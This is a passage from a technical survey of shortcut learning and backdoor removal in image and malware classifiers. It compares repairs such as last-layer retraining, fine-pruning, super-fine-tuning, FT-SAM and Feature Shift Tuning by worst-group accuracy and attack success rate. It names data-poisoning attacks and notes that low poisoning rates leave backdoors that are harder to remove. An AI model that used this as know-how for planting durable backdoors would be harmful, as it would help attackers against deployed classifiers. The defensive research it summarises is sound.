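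Group balance fitted the results much better. In the experiment described earlier, Hill and colleagues tried five ratios of minority to majority examples while keeping the total amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the network whose head was not retrained. At equal balance, retraining the head brought no significant gain, and a less balanced held-out set lowered worst-group accuracy.

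A head retrained at a given ratio also ended up with about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. The average correlation between the two was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, about 0.80 on MultiNLI and about 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35. With so few ratios, the coefficients are not very informative. The stronger evidence is that the direction of the change depended on which set was better balanced, and that a transformer gave matching results on the two image datasets.

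Equal group sizes are not always best, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite other work that found the best mixture for that dataset contains more examples from the majority groups. All of these repairs also assume that the network has learned both features, and Hill and colleagues leave open how it comes to do so.

### Balancing groups without group labels

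If balance explains the gain, methods that use no group labels must be balancing the groups indirectly. *Class-balanced last-layer retraining*, the method of LaBonte and colleagues, equalises only the classes. In CelebA, blond women are 14% of the data and blond men 1%. Giving the blond class half of the weight raises the share of blond men from 1% to about 3.3%, but there are still 14 blond women for every blond man.

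Hill and colleagues found two further reasons why this method had looked so good. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had retrained the head on half of the validation set, where the backgrounds are better balanced than in the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had balanced the classes in the first stage by showing examples of the smaller class more often. Training the whole network this way lowers worst-group accuracy, so part of the improvement from the new head came from reversing that loss. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the same proportions as the training set and did not balance the classes, retraining the head either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original.

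*Automatic feature reweighting*, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. The weight of example i is proportional to

β_y · exp(−γ pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of examples in the class, and γ sets how strongly errors count. With γ = 4.4, an image with a probability of 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of one with 0.99, other things being equal. Since the errors of a biased network are concentrated in the minority groups, this shifts weight towards them. In an example with four groups, Qiu and colleagues report total weights of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% at this setting, which is fairly close to 25% each. With γ = 0 the method reduces to class balancing.

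Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, also retrain only the head, but first try to find the shortcut. They look for images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, and learn a small set of directions in φ(x) that are enough to produce that shared prediction. They then train the new head to classify the images correctly from φ(x), but badly from only the part of φ(x) along those directions.

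They compared this with other repairs without using group labels, so their version of DFR balanced only the classes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 45.6% after ordinary training, 72.2% with this class-balanced DFR, 77.8% with automatic feature reweighting and 83.4% with ShortcutProbe. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% using DFR with group labels. The set-ups differ, but the 16-point gap between the two versions of DFR suggests that group labels help a lot on this dataset.

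Some of ShortcutProbe's benefit may come from how it selects and weights the held-out images rather than from finding shortcuts. In a test on chest X-rays, the method still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, although the learned directions did better.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Medical images are a harder test, because the shortcuts come from clinical practice and the images differ greatly from those in ImageNet. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant cases did. The researchers had to create the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images.

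| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before the repair, and that group's accuracy rose by 21 points. The usual definition picks the worst group separately before and after the repair. The gain is then smaller, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

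Patches still affected accuracy after the repair. Accuracy was 18 points higher with a patch than without one for benign lesions, and 13 points higher for malignant ones. The new head may have been able to tell real patches from pasted ones, which would have revealed the class of any lesion with a patch.

Le and colleagues mapped which parts of the image activated individual entries of φ(x) to see what the head was using. DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero. It dropped some entries that responded to patches and hardly to lesions, and kept some that responded only to lesions. But it also kept entries that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear head can't separate the two uses of such an entry, which is the blending problem that Ye and colleagues analysed in theory. The evidence is a few example images, and Le and colleagues warn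 that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not carry over to other datasets.

### Chest X-rays

Zheng and colleagues also tested repairs on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with combinations of race and sex as the possible shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 22.0% after ordinary training and rose to 72.7% with class-balanced DFR, 72.4% with automatic feature reweighting and 75.0% with ShortcutProbe. Just Train Twice, which trains a second whole network with extra weight on the first one's errors, reached 60.4%. Retraining the head thus took less computation than this full retraining and gave higher worst-group accuracy, but every repair lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to below 80%.

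Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, got a less favourable result on another CheXpert task, detecting a collapsed lung. The shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. On patients whose drain status pointed to the wrong diagnosis, DFR raised AUROC from 0.23 for a normally trained network to 0.45. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so even the network repaired with DFR did worse than guessing, which gives 0.5.

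Their own repair corrects the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, leaving the extractor and the head unchanged. Suppose 75% of the patients with a drain are sick and 25% of those without one. Converting both groups to a common rate of 50% divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others, so a score of 0.75 in the first group and a score of 0.25 in the second both become 0.5. A correction fitted on this principle raised the AUROC on the misleading cases from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered it on the other cases from nearly 1 to 0.73.

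Since the correction mainly shifts one group's scores relative to the other's, the network must already have been ranking sick patients above healthy ones within each group. This supports the claim of Kirichenko and colleagues that the core feature is present in the network, even though their repair, DFR, did poorly. DFR also scored slightly below ordinary training on two large pretrained medical networks with frozen extractors, by a measure that combines both kinds of case. But the test set had only 100 images, and DFR's results varied a lot between runs. A practical drawback of the correction is that someone has to know whether each new patient has a drain.

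Small datasets are a more general problem for head retraining. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared DFR and Group DRO with repairs that use explanations of the network's decisions. The tests used little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender had helped develop and which adds altered images to the training data to break the correlation. The validation set had so few minority examples that choosing the settings of any method became unreliable.

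Other medical comparisons omit head retraining. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested methods that train the whole network to store the shortcut separately from the core feature. Combining these methods with balanced sampling worked better than balanced sampling alone, but the results don't show how a new head trained on the same data would have compared.

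### Reactivating the shortcut

In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) asked whether a repaired network could still use the shortcut it had learned. Within each class, they found the direction in φ(x) that separates images with different backgrounds. They then tripled each test image's deviation from the class average along that direction and passed the result to the repaired network's own head. If the head does not use the background, its predictions should hardly change.

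A linear probe could predict the background of Waterbirds images within each class with 85.0% accuracy before any repair and 84.6% on average afterwards. DFR cannot change this accuracy because it freezes the extractor. The head's response to the amplified features was more informative. DFR was often less vulnerable than four methods adapted from *machine unlearning*, which tries to delete specific information from a trained model, but it was not stable on every dataset. The most stable network had been retrained from its ImageNet weights on balanced data. However, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds started at only 50.3%, compared with 81.3% for DFR, so it had less room to fall.

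Amplifying a feature threefold is artificial, and ordinary photographs may never produce such values. But the test shows that a model can have good worst-group accuracy while its head still responds to the shortcut.

### Limits of the benchmarks

Results for the same method on the same dataset differ considerably between studies, as these worst-group accuracies show.

| Study | Waterbirds, before → after | CelebA, before → after | Held-out data balanced by |
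|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | group |
| Le and colleagues | 72.9% → 91.3% | not tested | group |
| Zheng and colleagues | 80.3% → 90.3% | 45.6% → 72.2% | class |
| Lu and Ji | 11.8% → 81.3% | 36.7% → 81.7% | group |

Starting accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 11.8% to 80.3%, although all four studies used a ResNet-50. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how well the first stage of training went, so accuracy after the repair is the safer figure to compare.

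In all of these benchmarks, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. Refitting the head on data balanced for coloured patches won't necessarily stop it from relying on a ruler, a skin tone or a type of camera that also correlates with the diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the groups are defined by the patch.

Group labels are also hard to avoid. DFR needs them to fit the head, and Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that many methods that train without them still use them to choose settings. Nilesh Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids them in both training and tuning by looking for training images whose predicted label flips under a small fixed disturbance. Rebalancing the training data with these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.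 Measuring this improvement still required group labels on the test set.

Researchers in this area seldom train a network further after repairing it. They measure worst-group accuracy right after refitting the head, so these benchmarks don't measure how quickly the shortcut would return if the owner later fine-tuned the network on new data in which waterbirds mostly appear on water.

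## Removal trials on backdoored classifiers

Researchers test backdoor repairs on networks they have backdoored themselves. They add a trigger to part of a training set and train a network on the whole set. They then fine-tune the network on a small trigger-free set, without using what they know about the trigger. Afterwards, they measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). A real defender could not measure ASR, because that requires the trigger.

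Most trials on images use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and some version of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The defender usually gets a set of clean images 1% to 10% the size of the training set. The attacks differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets uses a small patch, as in the stop-sign experiment, while Blended faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. SSBA adds a faint pattern that is different for each image. The label-consistent attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label in the poisoned set is correct.

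### Neurons that stay silent on clean data

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports an early trial in which fine-tuning three poisoned networks on clean data gave mixed results. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, but only from 77% to 43.5% for a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% for a traffic-sign detector. For the detector, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, which makes a low ASR harder to reach.

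Their explanation was that the trigger activates neurons that output zero on every clean input and so, like the trigger weight in the two-weight model, receive no gradient from clean data. Their remedy, fine-pruning, first deletes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that are least active on clean data, stopping when accuracy starts to drop. It then fine-tunes the remaining network. This brought the ASR to 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs.

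The explanation is sound but incomplete, because it does not account for the face recogniser. That network also had neurons that fired for the trigger and hardly ever for clean faces, yet ordinary fine-tuning removed its backdoor completely. Changes to other weights must have been enough. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs do use, where fine-tuning ought to work better. Fine-tuning did work better for traffic signs, leaving an ASR of 41.9%, but for speech it left an ASR of 52%, slightly worse than with the earlier attack.

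### Super-fine-tuning

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case for fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that earlier attempts failed mostly because the learning rate was too low. When they fine-tuned poisoned networks at a constant rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after 100 epochs (passes through the data). At 0.001, the backdoor faded gradually. At 0.1, it was gone within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell.

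*Super-fine-tuning* alternates between high learning rates, meant to move the weights away from the backdoor, and low ones, meant to let the network recover its accuracy. For about the first ten epochs, the rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, falls back, and repeats. For the remaining epochs, it cycles between 0.0003 and 0.001.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor, 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning left the ASR at 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8% in 0.089 GPU-hours, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. It also sharply reduced the ASR for the other four attacks tested. Its compute time compares well with that of more elaborate defences. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, super-fine-tuning treated a BadNets model in 0.147 GPU-hours, while Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger for each class, took 0.997.

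Sha and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning on clean data made it easier for an outsider to work out if a given image was in the training set, as it could if the network memorised that data. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 61.8% of the time on a poisoned CIFAR-10 model and 56.9% after super-fine-tuning, so the repair slightly improved privacy.

Conventional fine-tuning worked better when the model was being adapted to a new task. In one trial with a poisoned general-purpose image encoder, training only a classifier on top of the frozen encoder left the ASR at 99.8%, while training all the weights reduced it to 12.7% after one epoch. In another trial, a poisoned CIFAR-100 classifier was adapted to CIFAR-10. Conventional fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% after 100 epochs, while super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% within three.

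Higher learning rates should help even in the two-weight model, where a rate ten times higher lets the core weight outgrow the trigger weight in about a tenth as many steps. The number of steps also depends on how many clean images the defender has. In the main trials by Sha and colleagues, the defender fine-tunes on a clean copy of the entire training set. This is realistic for someone who owned the data and paid another company to do the training, but that person could also train a new network, so the benefit of fine-tuning is that it saves computing time.

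Super-fine-tuning still brought the ASR of the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 down to 4.4% with a fifth of the data, but left it at 95.4% with a tenth. This may be partly because a tenth of the data gives a tenth as many steps per epoch. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 restored the effect but lowered that model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which is more than most other trials use. All the poisoned training sets had a poisoning rate of 10%, so the results do not show whether the method works on backdoors planted with fewer examples.

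### Fewer poisoned examples, a harder repair

Min and colleagues varied the poisoning rate to find out when vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing stop working. They planted four backdoors (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent) in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at rates from 0.5% to 20%, and tried three learning rates for each repair. The rate for the label-consistent attack can't exceed 10%, because the attack poisons only the target class, which is a tenth of the data.

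At rates of 10% and above, both repairs worked. Linear probing worked better, bringing the ASR below 5% for every attack while lowering clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 5% and below, both generally failed, although the label-consistent backdoor could still be removed at 5%. The table gives the ASR at the two lowest rates.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Untreated | Linear probing | Vanilla fine-tuning |
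|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 89.9% | 90.9% | 74.4% |

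Linear probing did not help. The average for vanilla fine-tuning makes it look more effective than it was against most of the attacks, because about 70% of the total reduction in ASR came from SSBA, the weakest backdoor before fine-tuning. For the other three attacks, average ASR fell only from 98.3% to 92.0%.

This result favors attackers, since poisoning fewer images takes less work, is harder to detect and leaves a backdoor that is harder to remove. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two larger networks and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

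The failure at low poisoning rates is better established than the success at high ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and gave the defender 2,500 clean images, more than twice as many as in the sweep. Vanilla fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.7% for BadNets but left it at 82.2% for Blended and 90.0% for SSBA. In Sha and colleagues' trial, conventional fine-tuning also failed against Blended at 10% poisoning. In the fine-pruning trial, the poisoned traffic-sign detector's training data included a triggered copy of every image. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore does not guarantee that vanilla fine-tuning will work. The trials differ in learning rates, network details and how the original model was trained, and any of these could move the threshold. Among these trials, only the sweep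 provides evidence on linear probing at high rates.

Chance probably matters too. Zhu and colleagues report that after vanilla fine-tuning, the Trojan backdoor had an ASR of 99.7% with 500 clean images, 35.5% with 2,500 and 99.6% with 5,000. More clean data should not bring a backdoor back, so the 35.5% may be largely due to chance in that run.

### Separable and entangled features

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate by where the feature extractor places triggered images. At a high rate, they argue, triggered images form their own cluster, away from the clean images of the target class, so a linear head can classify the two clusters differently. At a low rate, the triggered images lie among those of the target class, and the features are *entangled*. This is close to the case described earlier in which no new head can help. Vanilla fine-tuning can in principle change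 φ, but on their account it changes φ too little.

The separation between clean and triggered clusters only partly explains why linear probing works at high poisoning rates. Refitting the head must also happen to move the decision boundary past the triggered cluster, because fine-tuning on trigger-free data does not directly train the head to tell the two clusters apart.

The evidence for entanglement is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep close neighbours together. For the Blended attack at a 10% rate, the triggered images form a clearly separate group. At 1%, they overlap with the target class both before and after vanilla fine-tuning.

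A t-SNE plot is reasonable evidence about which points are neighbours, but the distances between groups and the sizes of groups mean little, and both can change with the settings or the random starting positions. A flat boundary could also separate groups in the original feature space, which has hundreds of dimensions, even if they overlap in the plot. A more direct test would be to train a linear classifier on φ(x) to distinguish triggered images from clean target-class images, and see how its accuracy changes with the poisoning rate.

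Zhu and colleagues read similar plots in nearly the opposite way. In their network with a Blended backdoor, the triggered images still form a tight cluster after vanilla fine-tuning, which they give as the reason for the high ASR. After their own repair, the triggered images are scattered among the clean ones, which they take as a sign of success. The two readings are compatible if the defender wants triggered images to mix with clean images from their true classes rather than from the target class. A separate cluster could be good or bad for the defender, depending on which side of the head's boundary it falls.

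When Min and colleagues reset the head to force the feature extractor to change, the attack success rate at low poisoning rates fell much further than with plain fine-tuning or linear probing. This is better evidence for the entanglement account. It shows that changing the features helps, but that would help whether or not entanglement was the original obstacle.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Changing how each training step is computed can also move a network further from its poisoned weights. Zhu and colleagues first examined how vanilla fine-tuning affects the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. The sizes of the neurons' weights barely changed. The gradients were very small, as expected for a network that already fits clean data. The neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weights, but their gradients were no larger than those of other neurons.

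FT-SAM uses *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss at the current weights w, and use it to find a temporary shift ε that raises the loss as much as possible within a set limit.
2. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, and apply that second gradient to the original weights w.

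The shift is

ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖,

where T is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute value of each weight, ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and ρ sets the limit. Because of T, large weights shift more. For two weights of 2 and 0.5 that both have a gradient of 0.1, ρ = 0.5 gives shifts of 0.97 and 0.06. The larger weight is four times the size of the smaller one, and its shift is sixteen times as large.

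At the shifted weights the network makes more mistakes on clean images, so the second gradient is larger than the first and moves the weights further. FT-SAM favours solutions that don't depend heavily on a few large weights. Zhu and colleagues found that it produced larger gradients for the neurons most tied to the backdoor and shrank their weights. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning stops too close to the old weights.

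FT-SAM still has the zero-gradient problem. In the two-weight model, the trigger weight has no gradient at the shifted weights either, so FT-SAM does not change it. The method can shrink only weights that affect the output on clean images at least slightly. Its success on real networks suggests that the neurons behind most of these backdoors do respond to clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over ten attacks was 95.7% before repair, 38.8% after vanilla fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy was about 92% after either repair. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, vanilla fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 89.6% to 41.8%. FT-SAM lowered it to 1.2% but also reduced clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%.

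FT-SAM seems to be less reliable at lower poisoning rates. Because the original code was not yet public, Min and colleagues tested a simplified version, at rates of 5% and below. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 87.8% to 22.1%, but one label-consistent backdoor at a 0.5% rate kept an ASR of 84.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, with a pretrained transformer, the average after treatment was 58.5%. These figures may understate FT-SAM's effectiveness, since Min and colleagues used a simplified version and were proposing a competing method.

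### Malware classifiers

A patch or faint overlay on an image has little to do with what the picture shows, but attackers of malware detectors can build triggers from features that harmless programs have. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested repairs on two such malware attacks, one on Windows programs from the EMBER dataset and the other on Android apps from AndroZoo. In both, the attacker wants the detector to classify malware as benign but cannot change any labels. The defender fine-tunes on clean data amounting to 10% of the training set.

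At poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing failed to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was at least 99.5% on EMBER and between 81.5% and 100% on AndroZoo. After linear probing, it was above 98% in every case. This agrees with the image results at low poisoning rates, but the study did not test rates of 10% or more, so it does not show whether the two methods become effective there.

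The EMBER figures are weaker evidence than they look. The attacker chose the features that push the detector most strongly towards "benign", so even a detector that had never seen poisoned data classified up to 90% of the triggered malware as benign. A repair that fully restored the model clean training would have produced could therefore still have an ASR of about 90%. Nguyen and colleagues' own method reached 15% to 18%, which means that it made the detector more likely to flag malware with these features than clean training does. Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 96.5%.

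AndroZoo is a fairer test because its trigger protects only one family of malware and a detector trained on clean data has an ASR close to zero. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the untreated detector had an ASR of 82.9%. Vanilla fine-tuning left it at 81.5%, and linear probing raised it to 98.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that benign apps which share features with the trigger reinforce the backdoor during fine-tuning. If so, the gradient inner product between clean data and the backdoor would be positive for some weights, which would make this kind of trigger harder to remove than one that is absent from clean data.

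Their repair finds suspect neurons by training a fresh network to imitate the activation statistics of the poisoned one and noting which weights have the largest gradients. It then adds noise to the poisoned model and fine-tunes it, reversing the updates to the suspect weights on every other pass. On AndroZoo, the attack success rate fell to between 0.9% and 13.3%, and clean accuracy dropped by about two points.

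### Current rankings

Vanilla fine-tuning was already a middling defence in 2023. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, its average ASR was 38.8%, which was lower than Neural Cleanse's 63.4% but higher than fine-pruning's 21.7% and much higher than the best methods achieved. More recent comparisons do not always include it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) compares its own repair with eight others, but not with vanilla fine-tuning or linear probing.

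To repair a network, they look for the smallest single change to φ(x) that would push every clean image into a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, they treat that class as the attacker's target. They then fine-tune the network to give clean images their true labels even when that change is applied. This provides approximate counterexamples to the backdoor without requiring the trigger. The table shows average ASR over six attacks, with 10% poisoning and clean data amounting to 5% of the training set. SAU, another of the methods compared, trains on adversarially altered images.

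| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6% | 13.6% | 65.4% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

FT-SAM did as well on CIFAR-10 as originally reported, but much worse on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The attack success rate there averaged 34.1% after FT-SAM, but it varied widely across the six attacks. FT-SAM nearly eliminated three of the backdoors, left Trojan at 43.5% and Blended at 60.8%, and had no effect on BadNets, which stayed at 100%. BadNets is the oldest and simplest of these attacks, and vanilla fine-tuning had removed it easily on CIFAR-10 in the 2023 trial.

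The same repair can also give opposite results in trials that look alike. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning and the same share of clean data, fine-pruning left an ASR of 0.8% in Zhu and colleagues' trial and 100% in Iwahana and colleagues' trial. The trials may have differed in the patch, the version of ResNet-18 and the training settings. A defender who does not know how the attacker made a suspect model cannot tell which result applies to it.

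### What the ASR leaves out

A low ASR does not mean that the repaired network handles triggered images correctly. If the target class is "aeroplane", a picture of a deer with the trigger lowers the ASR whether the network calls it a deer or a truck. The combined score that several of these studies use, the *defence effectiveness rating*, has the same gap. It is

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2,

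so a repair that changes nothing scores 50%. Vanilla fine-tuning scored 57% against Blended in Zhu and colleagues' trial, although 82.2% of triggered images still got the attacker's label.

Knowing the trigger can also affect which settings researchers choose. Min and colleagues raised ρ from 2 to 8 for their version of FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 because the original value did not remove enough of the backdoors. They also tried a range of thresholds for a neuron-pruning method and presented results with a low ASR and good accuracy. Both choices are fair to the competing methods because they show those methods at their best. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which usually favours the gentler setting, and would probably get a worse result than the published one.

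Finally, each ASR was measured once, at the end of the repair, using the exact trigger that the researchers planted. It does not cover untested backdoors or show how close the repaired weights are to ones where the backdoor works. Sha and colleagues found that even after super-fine-tuning had lowered the ASR to 7%, an attacker could plant the same backdoor again faster than they could plant it in a clean model.

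## Resetting part of the network before fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often stops too close to the poisoned weights. A reset moves the network away from them in one step, but fine-tuning then has to restore the useful behaviour that the reset destroyed.

### How the old head holds the features in place

The feature extractor receives its training signal through the head. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features φ(x) is

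(σ(s) − y) · w,

which is the model's error times the head's weights. If a clean image of the target class scores 4, the error is only −0.018, so fine-tuning barely moves its features. Any movement runs along w, the direction that the old head uses to recognise the target class, and the trigger works by pushing features along that same direction. A new random head gives a score close to 0 and an error close to −0.5, about 28 times as large. New heads usually have smaller weights than trained ones, which offsets part of the gain, but the features now also move in a different direction.

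Min and colleagues first trained only the feature extractor and kept the old head, but the features changed too little. They then reset the head and compared FT-init, which trains the whole network, with FE-tuning, which freezes the new head and trains only the extractor. On CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average attack success rate was 74.4% after vanilla fine-tuning, 52.6% after FT-init and 15.1% after FE-tuning. Clean accuracy was 93.6% with FT-init and 91.8% with FE-tuning.

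FT-init probably does less than FE-tuning because its new head can relearn nearly the same rule as the old one. The extractor already separates the clean classes, so the head soon fits them, the loss shrinks and the features stop changing. The same effect makes linear probing before fine-tuning good at preserving features. In FE-tuning the head is fixed, so only changes to the features can reduce the loss. This fits feature plots for one Blended backdoor, in which triggered images still overlapped with the target class after FT-init but formed a separate group after FE-tuning.

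Individual results varied widely around the averages. FT-init reduced the ASR of BadNets to 16.7% at a poisoning rate of 1% but only to 79.3% at 0.5%. FE-tuning left the label-consistent backdoor with an ASR of 65.0% at the 1% rate and 22.2% at the 0.5% rate, the opposite of the expected effect of poisoning rate.

### Feature Shift Tuning

FE-tuning costs accuracy because the head keeps its random weights. *Feature Shift Tuning* (FST), the repair that Min and colleagues recommend, lets the new head learn but penalises it for resembling the old one. After resetting the head, it minimises

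E[ℓ(wᵀφ(x), y)] + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖,

over both the head w and the weights of φ. The first term is the average loss on clean data. In the second, w_ori is the old head, ⟨w, w_ori⟩ multiplies the two heads entry by entry and adds up the results, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the constraint on its length, the head could lower the penalty indefinitely by growing in the direction opposite to w_ori. With the length fixed at C, the inner product equals C² times the cosine of the angle between the head and w_ori, so it depends only on the head's direction and ranges from C² when the two point the same way to −C² when they are opposite. Each training step applies the usual gradient update, subtracts a small multiple of w_ori from the head, and then rescales the head to its original length.

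The penalty applies only to the head, but it forces the extractor to change too. Suppose φ(x) has two entries and the old head is (2, 0). The old extractor outputs (1, 0) for target-class images and for any image with the trigger, and (−1, 0) for images of the other class without it. A new head of (0, 2) has the same length as the old one and an inner product of 0 with it. At first it gives every image a score of 0, so the extractor must start to encode the class in the second entry. It learns this from clean images, which contain the core feature but no trigger. A triggered image of the other class should then get a negative score, whatever its first entry is.

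This outcome is likely but not certain. The extractor could instead copy its first entry into the second, including the trigger's effect. The objective would allow this because the clean loss and the penalty would both be low, yet the backdoor would work as well as before. Min and colleagues note that pushing clean and triggered features apart would be the most direct approach, but the defender has no triggered images, so FST uses the old head as a stand-in for the features. Relying on this stand-in may be one reason why networks repaired with FST can relapse after further training.

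The results were very good when measured right after the repair. The table gives average ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. Most poisoning rates were between 0.5% and 5%.

| Dataset and network | Untreated | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8% (94.1%) | 43.9% (93.4%) | 11.8% (91.5%) | 0.5% (93.1%) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.1% (97.4%) | 67.0% (97.3%) | 43.9% (95.2%) | 0.4% (96.2%) |
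| Tiny ImageNet, Swin transformer | 95.4% (85.2%) | 1.9% (80.4%) | 0.01% (71.5%) | 0.2% (79.7%) |

Only FST worked on all three datasets. FE-tuning left most of the Blended backdoors on GTSRB nearly intact, with an ASR of 96.1% at a poisoning rate of 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, even FT-init worked. That network was a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the poisoned data for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, so the backdoor may have changed the feature extractor less.

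The tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB included Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features mixed together. FST reduced its ASR from 83.0% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.4% to 0.7% on GTSRB. Ten epochs of FST were enough on CIFAR-10, and the overall ASR stayed below 2% when the defender had only 50 clean images.

Most of FST's effect comes from its penalty, which is weighted by α. With α = 0, FST is essentially FT-init with a head of fixed length. As α rose from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets and Blended backdoors dropped below 5%. Larger values kept it below 4% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Min and colleagues used 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for GTSRB and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, though they conclude that the method is not sensitive to α. A defender with a new dataset would have to pick a value from this 200-fold range without being able to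 measure the ASR.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, suggest a possible cause, that the penalty isn't adjusted for the size of the head. They also ran the largest independent test of FST, comparing 16 repairs on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. Judged by medians, FST was hardly better than vanilla fine-tuning. Its ASR and loss of clean accuracy were slightly lower, but it was worse at restoring triggered images to their true labels. Only FT-SAM and SAU were clearly better than vanilla fine-tuning at reducing the ASR and restoring true labels, and both lost more clean accuracy.

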